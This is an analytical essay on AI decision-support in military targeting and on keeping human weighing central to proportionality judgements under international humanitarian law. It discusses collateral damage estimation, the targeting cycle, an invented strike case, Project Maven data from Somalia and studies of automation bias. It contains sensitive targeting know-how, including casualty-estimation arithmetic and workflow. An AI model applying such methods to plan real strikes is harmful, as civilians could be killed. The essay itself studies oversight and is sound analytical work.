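# Keeping human reasoning central to proportionality judgements in AI-supported targeting: proposed safeguards, their feasibility and their effect

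## How a proportionality judgement is made and where AI enters it

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, allows an attack on a military target even when the attacker expects it to kill civilians, provided the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker hopes to gain. This condition is the rule of proportionality. Before each strike, somebody has to make a proportionality judgement, which means deciding whether the strike would break the rule. That judgement has long relied on estimates prepared by other people, but software increasingly prepares them. Armed forces now use AI systems that suggest targets, match weapons to them and forecast how many civilians will die. Lawyers, humanitarian organisations and legislators worry that software may gradually take over the judgement itself without anyone having chosen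 this, and they have proposed safeguards to keep it with people. Whether these safeguards make sense depends on what the judgement consists of.

### The rule and its elements

The proportionality rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental" civilian deaths, injuries or property damage, or a combination of these, that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that they expect to do such harm. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC),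 the humanitarian organisation most closely tied to the Geneva Conventions, considers the rule part of customary law, which binds all sides in every armed conflict, including civil wars.

Nearly every word of the formula is open to argument. In June 2016, around twenty military, government and academic experts discussed it for two days in Quebec, and Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports where they agreed and disagreed.

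In the phrase "expected incidental harm", "expected" means that the judgement is made before the strike, and "incidental" covers harm to people and things other than the target. Deaths, injuries and wrecked buildings plainly count. The experts disagreed about displacement. Some counted it whenever an attacker could foresee it and link it to a particular attack, while others counted it only if it would lead to death or injury, as when families flee their homes in freezing weather. They also disagreed about reverberating effects, meaning harm that an attack causes indirectly, such as a hospital losing power because bombs hit the power station. One expert wanted to stop counting after a single causal step. Several others replied that the treaty requires the advantage to be direct but does not require this of the harm, so foreseeable harm counts even if it arrives late. A British military manual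 supports their view with the example of an attack on a fuel depot. If the attackers expect burning fuel to flow into a residential area, they must count the people it would injure.

There is a limit, though, to how far a commander must trace the effects of an attack. One expert followed a chain from a ship sunk in the Strait of Hormuz, through oil prices and cuts to bread subsidies, to deaths from malnutrition in other countries, and concluded that no commander has to reason that far.

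The words "concrete and direct" limit which military advantages count. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol interprets them as requiring a substantial and relatively close advantage, which rules out gains that are barely perceptible or appear only in the long term. Political gains do not count, nor does breaking the population's morale. However, an attack's value can come from its role in a larger operation. In 1944 the Allies bombed bridges and airfields around the Pas de Calais mainly to make the Germans expect the landing there, and those raids look pointless if assessed individually. The chance of failure also matters. Prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia argued in the Gotovina case that the value assigned to a target must fall as the likelihood of missing it rises.

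How broadly or narrowly a military interprets these two phrases can decide the outcome before any weighing starts. The ICRC complained in its 2024 report on contemporary armed conflicts that some states define military advantage ever more broadly while excluding long-term effects from incidental harm.

The treaty does not define "excessive", and military manuals mostly offer easy examples. Bombarding a village because one sniper is in it would be excessive, but bombing an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field would not. The hard cases lie in between, and the Quebec meeting could not resolve one in which a strike was expected to kill the leader of the Islamic State group, two junior commanders and about fifteen civilians, and to damage a nearby school. One expert felt that the case had no clear answer. Most of the others thought this uncertainty in the law was acceptable.

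Gisel breaks the reasoning into two phases. The decision-maker first gives a value to the expected harm and another to the anticipated advantage, then compares the two.

### The reasonable commander

The treaty sets no numerical threshold, so lawyers compare the judgement with what a hypothetical competent commander, acting in good faith, would have decided on the information reasonably available at the time. This "reasonable commander" standard grew out of criminal law. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed it in 2000. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the tribunal asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information.

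Hindsight is therefore irrelevant to whether a strike was lawful. A strike is not unlawful merely because it kills forty people whom nobody could have known about, and one that kills nobody may still have been unlawful when the commander ordered it. The "available" information includes both a system's forecast and a patrol report that contradicts it. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* notes that commanders must assess information from all available sources, and that relying solely on one system's output for a legal assessment is unlikely to meet that duty.

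It is less clear how much agreement the standard produces. The committee on the NATO bombing expected that many commanders would agree when harm was clearly disproportionate. Yet some of the experts in Quebec had put the same scenario to different militaries and received radically different answers. Several experts saw no problem with this, because reasonable commanders can differ, but one objected that a law whose only criterion was "reasonableness" would not provide much of a standard. The standard probably rules out decisions no competent officer would defend, but leaves a wide range of permissible decisions where it matters who decides.

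### Distinction and precautions

Two other duties apply to the same strike, and discussions of AI targeting often conflate them with proportionality. One is distinction, which limits attacks to combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The ICRC's legal casebook lists this as a separate requirement, which an attack must meet before the amount of incidental harm is considered. If a system mistakes a bakery for a barracks, that is an error of distinction, however few people die.

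The separate duty of precaution requires all feasible steps to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for instance by using a smaller weapon, choosing another hour or giving a warning. It applies even when the expected harm is well short of excessive. If waiting a day would have halved the expected civilian deaths without any military disadvantage, a commander who did not wait has broken this duty, even if the deaths were not excessive.

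Armed forces take the steps in different orders. According to Gisel, the US process assesses proportionality at the end, once planners have taken the feasible precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. Some experts thought the US order saved effort. Others saw a risk that officers would treat an attack as proportionate merely because they had taken precautions. All the experts agreed that proportionality has to be assessed, or reassessed, as the last step, because a precaution can change both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage. For example, a strike at night may spare civilians, but there may also be fewer enemy fighters in the building.

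### The targeting cycle

For planned strikes, US and NATO forces use a six-phase targeting cycle that runs from setting objectives to assessing the results. In practice, staff go back and forth between the phases.

| Phase | What people do | Where a decision-support system can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander sets the aims of the operation | Simulates possible courses of action |
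| 2. Target development | Analysts find, verify and rank possible targets | Searches imagery and communications; nominates and ranks targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the harm | Recommends a weapon; forecasts damage and civilian deaths |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander approves targets; staff assign aircraft or artillery | Compares options; allocates resources |
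| 5. Execution | Crews confirm the target, check again for civilians, then strike or hold back | Tracks the target; updates the picture |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts compare the results with the forecast | Measures damage from imagery |

Most reported uses of AI are in phases 2, 3 and 5. The commander gives approval in phase 4, after target nomination, weapon choice and harm estimation have shaped the file the commander reviews.

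A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person estimates, rankings or recommendations, but does not itself launch an attack. Such tools are much older than current AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe the traditional kind as a set of fixed rules that always turn the same input into the same output, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn their own rules from large datasets, and it is often hard to trace how they reached an output.

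The kind of output these systems produce is also changing. The ICRC contrasts a system that labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that predicts, with 85% confidence, that it is an enemy tank and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The second kind of system can combine several steps that each used to involve a person into a single proposal that the user approves or rejects.

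Analysts build the target file and estimate the civilian harm. A legal adviser reviews the file and advises on whether the attack would be lawful. The commander makes the decision and is responsible for it, but passes it to a superior if expected civilian deaths exceed a set number, called the casualty threshold. Even after approval, a pilot who finds far more civilians at the target than predicted must reconsider the attack.

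When a target appears without warning, staff must make the same judgement with less time and less intelligence, and soldiers under fire often cannot raise their heads to look for civilians. Gisel records that if the soldiers call for artillery or air support, the operations centre can make a hasty version of the judgement for them. Staff there look at the direction of fire, whether the area is populated and what protected buildings are nearby, and the officer in charge decides on the advice of the artillery specialist and the lawyer.

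### What goes into a collateral damage estimate

The forecast that reaches the commander is a collateral damage estimate, a prediction of the civilian deaths and damage a strike will cause. The best-documented method is in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to the US armed forces. The method is based on tables giving each weapon's collateral effects radius, roughly the distance from the point of impact within which it threatens people and buildings. The analysis has five levels. The first is an initial look at the target, the second covers precision-guided weapons in general, the third covers the particular weapon and how to use it, and the fourth is a refined analysis that includes ways of reducing the effects. Analysts estimate casualties only at the fifth level, using a table of population density, a worksheet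 and a "casualty factor" for the type of weapon. In outline, they multiply the population density by the area affected and then by the factor.

Analysts must qualify and be certified to use the method, and a central registry tracks them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 edition of the instruction barred imagery more than 90 days old, but allowed it up to 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The rule is sensible, but it can miss changes in population, since the number of people in a building can double without the building looking any different from above.

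Under the 2015 edition, specialists assess some hazards. A defence agency models plumes of chemical or radioactive material, and naval hydrologists estimate the casualties if a dam breaks. But someone has to identify a hazard before specialists can assess it. Collateral damage estimates commonly leave out secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off fuel or ammunition. They also tend to omit people missing from the population tables and slower harm, such as illness after the water supply fails.

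Casualty forecasts can be too high or too low. The trade publication Defense Daily quoted an argument that they should be checked against results, because a better model would free commanders from false concern where the US overestimates casualties, and recalibration could fix the error where it systematically underestimates them. Outsiders can hardly check the forecasts' accuracy because the later edition that Defense Daily describes is classified.

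Militaries do not claim that the estimate settles the legal issue. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". The American instruction is stricter. Commanders must apply the method when they evaluate proportionality, but the evaluation remains a further step. The experts in Quebec similarly said that commanders understand the estimate to be a scientific and statistical tool for one side of the comparison, not a proportionality assessment.

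### An apartment block at night

In an invented case, a communications centre occupies the top floor of a city apartment block. The enemy headquarters uses it to direct units in the district, and the attacker's staff think that destroying it would cut those units off for about two days. A decision-support system nominates the centre as a target, recommends a single guided bomb at two in the morning and forecasts six civilian deaths. It takes the number of residents from a night-time population table. Since analysts compiled that table, displaced families have moved into the block and somebody has stored fuel in the basement, but the system has no data on either change.

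Suppose the table implies that 24 people are within the area the bomb affects, and the factor for deaths is one quarter. Multiplying 24 by 0.25 gives the six deaths. If the families have raised the true number of people to 60, the same arithmetic gives fifteen, but the original calculation would not reveal the error because every step worked as designed. The fuel also affects the forecast, because a fire that starts in the basement changes the area affected. Correcting the density alone would therefore not be enough.

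Much of what the commander needs here is an estimate of fact: how many people are asleep in the building, how many floors would collapse, whether the fire would reach the fuel, how soon the enemy could get another transmitter working. Better data would improve these estimates, and an investigator could in principle check them afterwards.

Deciding how much two days of enemy silence are worth, and whether six deaths, or fifteen, would be too many for it, requires weighing values. Investigators cannot settle these questions with evidence from the strike site. The ICRC holds that the law requires people to do the weighing, though they may use a system's output to inform themselves. Whether software could do it as well is disputed.

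The two kinds of reasoning are harder to separate than this suggests. Suppose an analyst hears a rumour of fuel and puts the chance that it is true at one in five. That figure is an estimate of fact, but accepting that chance on behalf of the people upstairs is a value judgement. Even the figure of six reflects a choice, because whoever designed the forecast decided to count deaths and leave out the injured and the homeless, although the treaty's list of harms includes more than deaths.

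If the commander approves the strike and many more than six people die, the strike's lawfulness will depend on what the staff could reasonably have known. If an aid agency had reported the families to the operations centre a week earlier, the information was available, and the gap in the system's data is no excuse. If no such report existed, the next issue is precautions, including whether the staff could feasibly have watched the entrance for an evening before bombing the building.

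Three main safeguards are meant to ensure that people do the weighing in cases like this one. A mandatory qualitative review would have a person state in words, before the strike, the expected harm, the expected advantage and why the harm is or is not excessive in relation to the advantage. Training in the limits of models would teach commanders, lawyers and analysts what a figure like the six deaths is based on and what it leaves out. Override records would document each decision to strike or hold back against the system's recommendation, along with the recommendation and the person's reasons.

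## Why human reasoning should stay central, and the case against

The claim that human reasoning stays central can mean at least three things, and an armed force can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Any force that uses a decision-support system can make the claim, because such a system leaves the launch of an attack to a person.

### Approving, weighing and answering

"Human reasoning" may mean only that a person gives the final approval. It may mean that a person decides how much weight to give the expected harm and advantage, and whether the harm is excessive. Or it may mean that a person can explain the decision afterwards and answer for it to a superior, an investigator or a court.

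Suppose the system in the apartment block example prints "proportionate" beside its forecast of six deaths. The officer on duty has thirty files to clear before midnight, and approves the strike because six is below the casualty threshold and the legal adviser has signed the form. Although a person approved the strike, nobody weighed the expected deaths against the military advantage. The officer never considered what two days of enemy silence were worth, the adviser only checked that the file was complete, and the system compared two numbers using a setting that an engineer chose before the war. If an investigator asks why six deaths were acceptable, the officer can only reply that the system rated the strike as proportionate. A court might still convict the officer for a decision that nobody can justify.

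The explanation given for a strike also does not always reflect how carefully the commander weighed it. A commander may think hard about a strike, write nothing down and forget the reasons within a year. Or a staff officer may write a fluent justification for a strike that the commander approved at a glance.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) is mostly about weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. It warns that someone who attacks solely on the basis of a system's output is acting as a "human rubber stamp". According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), a person whose approval the system needs may still be unable to intervene, because they understand too little about the system or its effects, cannot follow every step, are too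 slow, or trust the machine too much.

### No common unit

The usual legal argument for leaving proportionality judgements to humans has four steps. First, civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so comparing them is not a calculation. Second, the comparison depends on the context of each attack. Third, the law requires people to make the comparison. Fourth, a system may therefore inform the judgement but may not make it. Lawyers often don't separate these steps, but some are much stronger than others, and only the second depends heavily on what software can do.

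To illustrate the claim about units, suppose a designer tells the software that one day of enemy silence is worth four civilian deaths. Two days are then worth eight, so the strike on the block passes with six expected deaths and fails with fifteen. If the designer sets the rate at two deaths a day, the strike also fails with six expected deaths. The arithmetic is correct both times, but the answer depends on a rate that no measurement could supply.

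The example shows that somebody has to decide how many deaths two days of silence are worth. A commander who approves the strike implies that they are worth at least six. If the software's designer decides this instead, the designer has done part of the weighing, perhaps years earlier and without knowing anything about the building. The example does not show that software cannot make the comparison, since people routinely compare things that have no common unit, as judges do when they set a prison term for a broken jaw.

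Calculation is also part of proportionality reasoning, so lawyers cannot call it foreign. Gunneflo and Noll, in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that AI suits proportionality thinking unusually well because both build on cost-benefit analysis. They trace this analysis from American law to American warfare and its decision-support systems, and from there to the law of armed conflict. They describe even the legal commentaries on proportionality as an "analogue" form of decision support. They also think that proportionality has grown from a space for discretion within particular rules into a "master norm", which changes other rules by stealth and lets new technologies pass as lawful.

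*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the related argument that applying relatively indeterminate targeting rules becomes more mechanical and seems more objective when AI is used. If these accounts are right, human weighing could disappear without any state amending the treaty, because officers and lawyers already partly think of it as a calculation.

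*Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and colleagues, 2022) presents a weighting model, intended for military decision-support systems, that compares the harm and the advantage expected from an attack. Any such model needs a rate for weighing harm against advantage. The model can usefully make the choice of rate visible, but it cannot show that the choice is right.

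*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a human operator and an AI system assessing one attack together. In the scenario, planners want to use a software flaw to shut down an air-defence network's command servers for 60 minutes so aircraft can get through. The servers are in a coastal city, and the attack might also cut hospital data links and maritime traffic control.

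The model follows six quantities: the operator's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the operator's trust in the AI, the operator's workload, and the authority delegated to the AI. Maathuis and Cools chose a starting value for each, such as 0.50 for the operator's expertise and 0.40 for the AI's competence. Equations then change the values over a one-hour planning window. The equation for delegated authority, U, is:

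dU/dt = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

Here T is trust (0.40), S is shared understanding (0.25) and σ is the uncertainty of the environment (0.35). These starting values give a rate of 0.18, so the AI's authority begins to rise.

The simulation outputs a "proportionality score" that weighs military advantage against collateral damage. For the first half hour the score is slightly positive, as the operator and the AI learn from each other. Then trust collapses because uncertainty is high, the AI loses its authority, and the score turns negative. It is positive for only 44% of the window. Maathuis and Cools treat this as failing the legal test, so the team has to delay, re-plan or abort.

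The fall occurs because military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so the attack becomes less valuable when the operator stops trusting the software. This is strange, because in law the advantage lies in what the attack does to the enemy. An hour without enemy air defences is worth the same whether or not the operator trusts the planning tool. The treaty also has no rule about how much of an hour a score must stay positive.

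Maathuis and Cools's simulation might help researchers think about trust and workload, but it is not evidence that software can compute proportionality. They consider the model effective because it reproduces behaviour expected from military doctrine, such as taking authority away from the AI when uncertainty is high. However, they wrote that behaviour into the equations, as the minus sign before σ shows, and they did not compare the score with any real commander's decisions.

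### Context, and what models can now do

Proportionality has to be judged case by case. Critics say a statistical model assesses each case by its resemblance to its training data, so it will miss whatever is new or peculiar about the attack at hand.

That is a fair description of many systems in military use. A program that labels vehicles, or one that multiplies a population table by a casualty factor, has no way to account for the displaced families in the apartment block. The ICRC adds that training data can lose its value quickly once a war begins, because each side tries to deceive the other and keeps changing how it operates.

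As a claim about AI in general, however, it is out of date. Language models in 2026 accept ordinary text, so staff could give one the casualty forecast, a patrol report, the aid agency's message about the families and the rumour of fuel in the basement together. The model could flag that the population table is older than the families' arrival, and that a basement fire would change the area affected. A critic writing in 2020 could reasonably have thought that software couldn't do this. Testing is needed to establish how reliably a model would do it when an enemy is planting false reports, and armed forces rarely publish such tests.

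Wood and Rebera defend a stronger version of the argument, that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that nobody can codify. If anyone could codify these abilities, they say, engineers would probably already have built them into the machine. A targeting system may, for example, correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets but miss a moral reason not to attack them. The argument is strong against software that follows written rules, but weaker against a language model, which learns from examples and can pick up patterns that no programmer wrote down. Wood and Rebera also object that no one can train a system on every factor that might matter, but no one can train a commander on every factor either.

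Reading about a situation is different from being responsible for finding out about it. A model cannot take the aid agency's message into account if it never received it, but a commander who has not received it may have a duty to ask. This argument for human weighing rests on duties, so it would hold however much models improved, whereas the argument that models cannot understand context would have to be defended again after every new release.

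### Why the law addresses persons

The premise about responsibility does not depend on humans judging proportionality better than machines. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. The ICRC concludes that humans must determine whether their attacks are lawful and remain accountable for those determinations, because the law binds the people using a system, not the system itself. Even if a future system judged proportionality better than any general, no court could try it, no army could discipline it, and it would have no obligations to the families of those killed.

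This premise alone does not show that a human must make the proportionality judgement, so its defenders need a further argument. A government could make whoever approves a strike liable for it, much as a captain answers for a ship. Someone would then be answerable for every attack, even if nobody had weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

One argument for human reasoning rests on the reasonable commander standard, which expects a commander to draw a conclusion from the available information. An officer who merely adopts an AI system's verdict has not done this. This reading is plausible, and the ICRC's position fits it, but the treaty does not describe the mental process a commander must go through. Commanders have always relied on staff and lawyers, but a lawyer, unlike an AI system, is a person with legal duties whom the commander can question until the reasoning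 is clear.

The standard also depends on commanders continuing to reason. Officers learn what is reasonable from training, their legal advisers and one another. If most of them adopted a system's assessments, the standard would become circular, since following the system would count as reasonable mainly because most officers did it.

Some critics also argue on moral grounds that a decision to accept civilian deaths should come from someone who is mortal and can grasp what a death means. This argument, too, applies however capable a model is. Mortality is less persuasive as a safeguard, because a mortal officer can still be callous, and being mortal did not make the officer with thirty files think about the people in the block.

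Even if the argument succeeds, it is not always clear when a system has stopped informing the judgement and started making it. The forecast of six deaths is information and the word "proportionate" is a verdict, but much of what decision-support systems produce lies between the two. A ranked list of options contains no verdict, but it may decide the matter if the commander looks only at the top option and never learns what the software discarded. An early verdict can also discourage precautions, because staff have less reason to ask whether they should watch the entrance for an evening once a file is marked "proportionate". The duty to take feasible precautions applies regardless. How much such outputs influence people's judgement, through automation bias or anchoring, is an empirical question.

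The argument is therefore strongest when it relies on responsibility and on the hidden choice of a rate. It supports banning software from making the proportionality judgement, but not from helping to establish the facts.

### The case against

Opponents can question how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unreliable Protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, which published an account of the experiment, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and a group of laypeople.

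The participants read about attacks on legitimate military targets that would also kill civilians. To assess reliability, the researchers checked whether the experts' answers converged, whether the answers responded to things that should matter, such as the military value of the target, and whether irrelevant details shifted them. The Israel Democracy Institute's Hebrew report on the work lists some of these details: the order of the scenarios, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether participants had just seen an unrelated number.

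In the experiment, academics and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to relevant factors. They understood that a more valuable target can justify more civilian deaths, but disagreed widely about how many. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, describes the experiment as showing that experts in the law or ethics of war could not reasonably agree on how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect.

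This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep the weighing human, and it matches the disagreement between militaries that experts reported in Quebec. For the people in the apartment block, it means their lives may depend on who is on duty, which an opponent can fairly call arbitrary. Software would apply the same rate every night. A parliament could debate that rate in public and change it, which it cannot do with the rates that several hundred officers apply privately.

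The reply is that if experts disagree widely, software has no benchmark to learn from, because evidence from the strike site cannot settle whether harm was excessive either. A model trained on experts' answers would learn an average, or the opinions of whoever supplied the examples. It would be consistent but not necessarily right. If it allowed too much civilian harm for a given military advantage, it would make the same mistake in every strike, whereas commanders make different mistakes.

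But none of this shows that the commanders were right, since their judgements lack a benchmark for the same reason. The experiment is also a survey, while officers in an operations room have legal advisers and can ask for more intelligence. Discussion might bring their answers closer together, or the most senior person's view might prevail.

*In Bello Proportionality* responds to the disagreement by turning to virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character and practical wisdom of the person acting. Wood and Rebera work in the same tradition. On this view, whether a commander arrives at six deaths or nine matters less than whether the commander took the deaths seriously and saw the situation clearly. That is a reason to have a person do the weighing. But the standard would be awkward for an investigator to apply, because they would have to assess an officer's character from a strike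 file.

Another objection concerns the facts that go into the judgement. In *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023), Meerveld and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI can itself be irresponsible. The duty of precaution gives this argument some legal support. If an army had software that could have found the displaced families by comparing footage of the entrance with the aid agency's report, but didn't use it, the army would have trouble claiming that it had taken every feasible step to spare the families.

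The ICRC accepts much of this. It says that careful use of AI may allow faster and more comprehensive analysis, help staff choose weapons that do less harm, and gather public information about where civilians are. It also wants armed forces to consider tools built specifically to protect civilians, such as software that tracks civilian populations or recognises protective emblems. These uses all improve the information that a person then weighs, so they are compatible with keeping that judgement human.

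A more difficult objection is that letting software do the weighing as well might produce better outcomes. If a trial found that strikes following a system's verdicts killed fewer civilians than strikes commanders judged for themselves, insisting on human weighing would lead to more civilian deaths. The civilians at risk would presumably prefer that commanders follow the system.

Such a trial would be hard to interpret. If the two sets of strikes achieved the same military advantage, the system would have found a less harmful way to achieve it, a precaution the law already requires attackers to take when it is feasible. If the advantages differed, the researchers would have to decide how many deaths the difference was worth before they could say which set was better, and that decision is itself a proportionality judgement. Outcome data can therefore strongly support using AI in precautions,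 but they cannot show that a system has struck the right balance between lives and advantage.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Project Maven

There is little public data on whether AI lowers civilian harm, even when it is used as a source of information. One of the few attempts to check concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose early software used computer vision to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. The US military began using it in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared the two years before that date with the two years after, using records from Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian harm from military action. Airwars published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

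| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 or so reflect deadlier strikes. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance alone, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

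The increase also has other possible explanations. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, said that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" changed dramatically. The looser rules covered the whole period after Maven's arrival but only about nine months of the period before it. According to Bot Mutiny, the analysis itself also mentions that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors.

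To separate Maven's effect from these changes, a researcher would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) accepts that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Shabibi makes the more limited claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Palantir, the company behind the current Maven system, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

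The early software may also be a poor guide to today's. Bot Mutiny, citing Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models were first trained on footage from there. Current systems are presumably much better at detection.

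Better detection does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths, though. One of Maven's aims was to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so if software helps a force carry out twice as many lawful strikes, civilian deaths may rise even if no single strike is excessive.

A 2019 case from Syria shows another way detection can fail to protect civilians. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. Shabibi recounts that the ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from work, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Maven had found a real vehicle and a person had ordered the attack, but the commander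 could not tell from the detection who was inside.

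## How AI advice can change the person's judgement

Even when a person makes the final decision, a decision-support system can change what they notice, which number they start from and, over the years, what they can do without help. Researchers have studied these effects for decades, mostly in aviation and healthcare. They distinguish automation bias, anchoring, cognitive offloading, deskilling and algorithm aversion, and each would cause a different problem at the apartment block.

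### Five effects on one strike file

Automation bias means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Romeo and Conti (2025) distinguish two types of error in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it against other information. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A commander makes an error of commission by relying on the forecast of six deaths to approve the strike, without reading the aid agency's message on file about the displaced families. It is an error of omission if nobody asks about the basement because the screen shows no fuel warning.

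Anchoring is the tendency for the first number a person sees to pull their later estimates and judgements towards it, and it can affect even people who do not trust the software at all. Suppose the staff learn about the families only after the forecast arrives, and the new evidence on its own would suggest twelve deaths. A commander who first saw a forecast of six might revise it to nine, while one who first saw twenty might revise it to fifteen. Both would sincerely call the result their own. Anchoring is hard to spot afterwards because the file shows that the commander departed from the system's number.

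The first number might also affect how a commander weighs the expected deaths. Fifteen deaths may come as a relief to someone who expected twenty, while nine may alarm someone who expected six. A high first estimate could therefore lead a commander to expect more deaths but give them less weight.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. For example, an analyst who used to count lit windows to estimate how many people were in a building stops because the system supplies a figure. This may be sensible, and few people would want to work out blast radii by hand. But an analyst who studied the windows might also have noticed new washing lines on the balconies, which can be a sign that more people have moved in.

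Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after long reliance on a system. It might go unnoticed until analysts lose access to the system, for example because the enemy jams the network, and have to estimate the deaths themselves.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an output that should have been followed, and it can endanger civilians. For example, if a system uses recent phone data to forecast twenty civilian deaths, and the commander dismisses the forecast because the system was wrong last week, the commander may approve an attack that kills those civilians.

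### Following wrong advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested automation bias in a simulated drone campaign. Participants saw eight images of possible destinations for about two-thirds of a second each, every image marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

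The robot's opinions were random, so it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. It had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was theirs.

| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the choice to fire or hold back when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
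| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy in the online experiment fell below 50%. This can happen because participants were usually right at first, so a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong. Most participants changed their minds even though they had committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, an order that some proposed safeguards would require.

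The robot's appearance made little difference. People switched in 67.9% of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and 65.1% of those with a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box, which is much closer to how targeting software looks.

The participants, though, never learned whether their earlier answers had been right, and they had no second source to consult, whereas a targeting officer can open the patrol report or ask for another hour of drone footage. In the online experiment, they rated the robot as clearly better at the task than themselves. Someone who believes that has good reason to switch, so their mistake was to overrate the robot. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

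Experiments on doctors show that expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In one described by Romeo and Conti, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of highly experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience protected readers mainly against errors of commission, while errors of omission were similar in all groups. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that cockpit interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

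Recent studies of language models have found similar effects. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art language model gave them wrong advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues on difficult eye cases, in which clinicians grew more confident with a conversational AI's help even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. A commander's confidence may therefore be poor evidence that they have checked the AI's advice.

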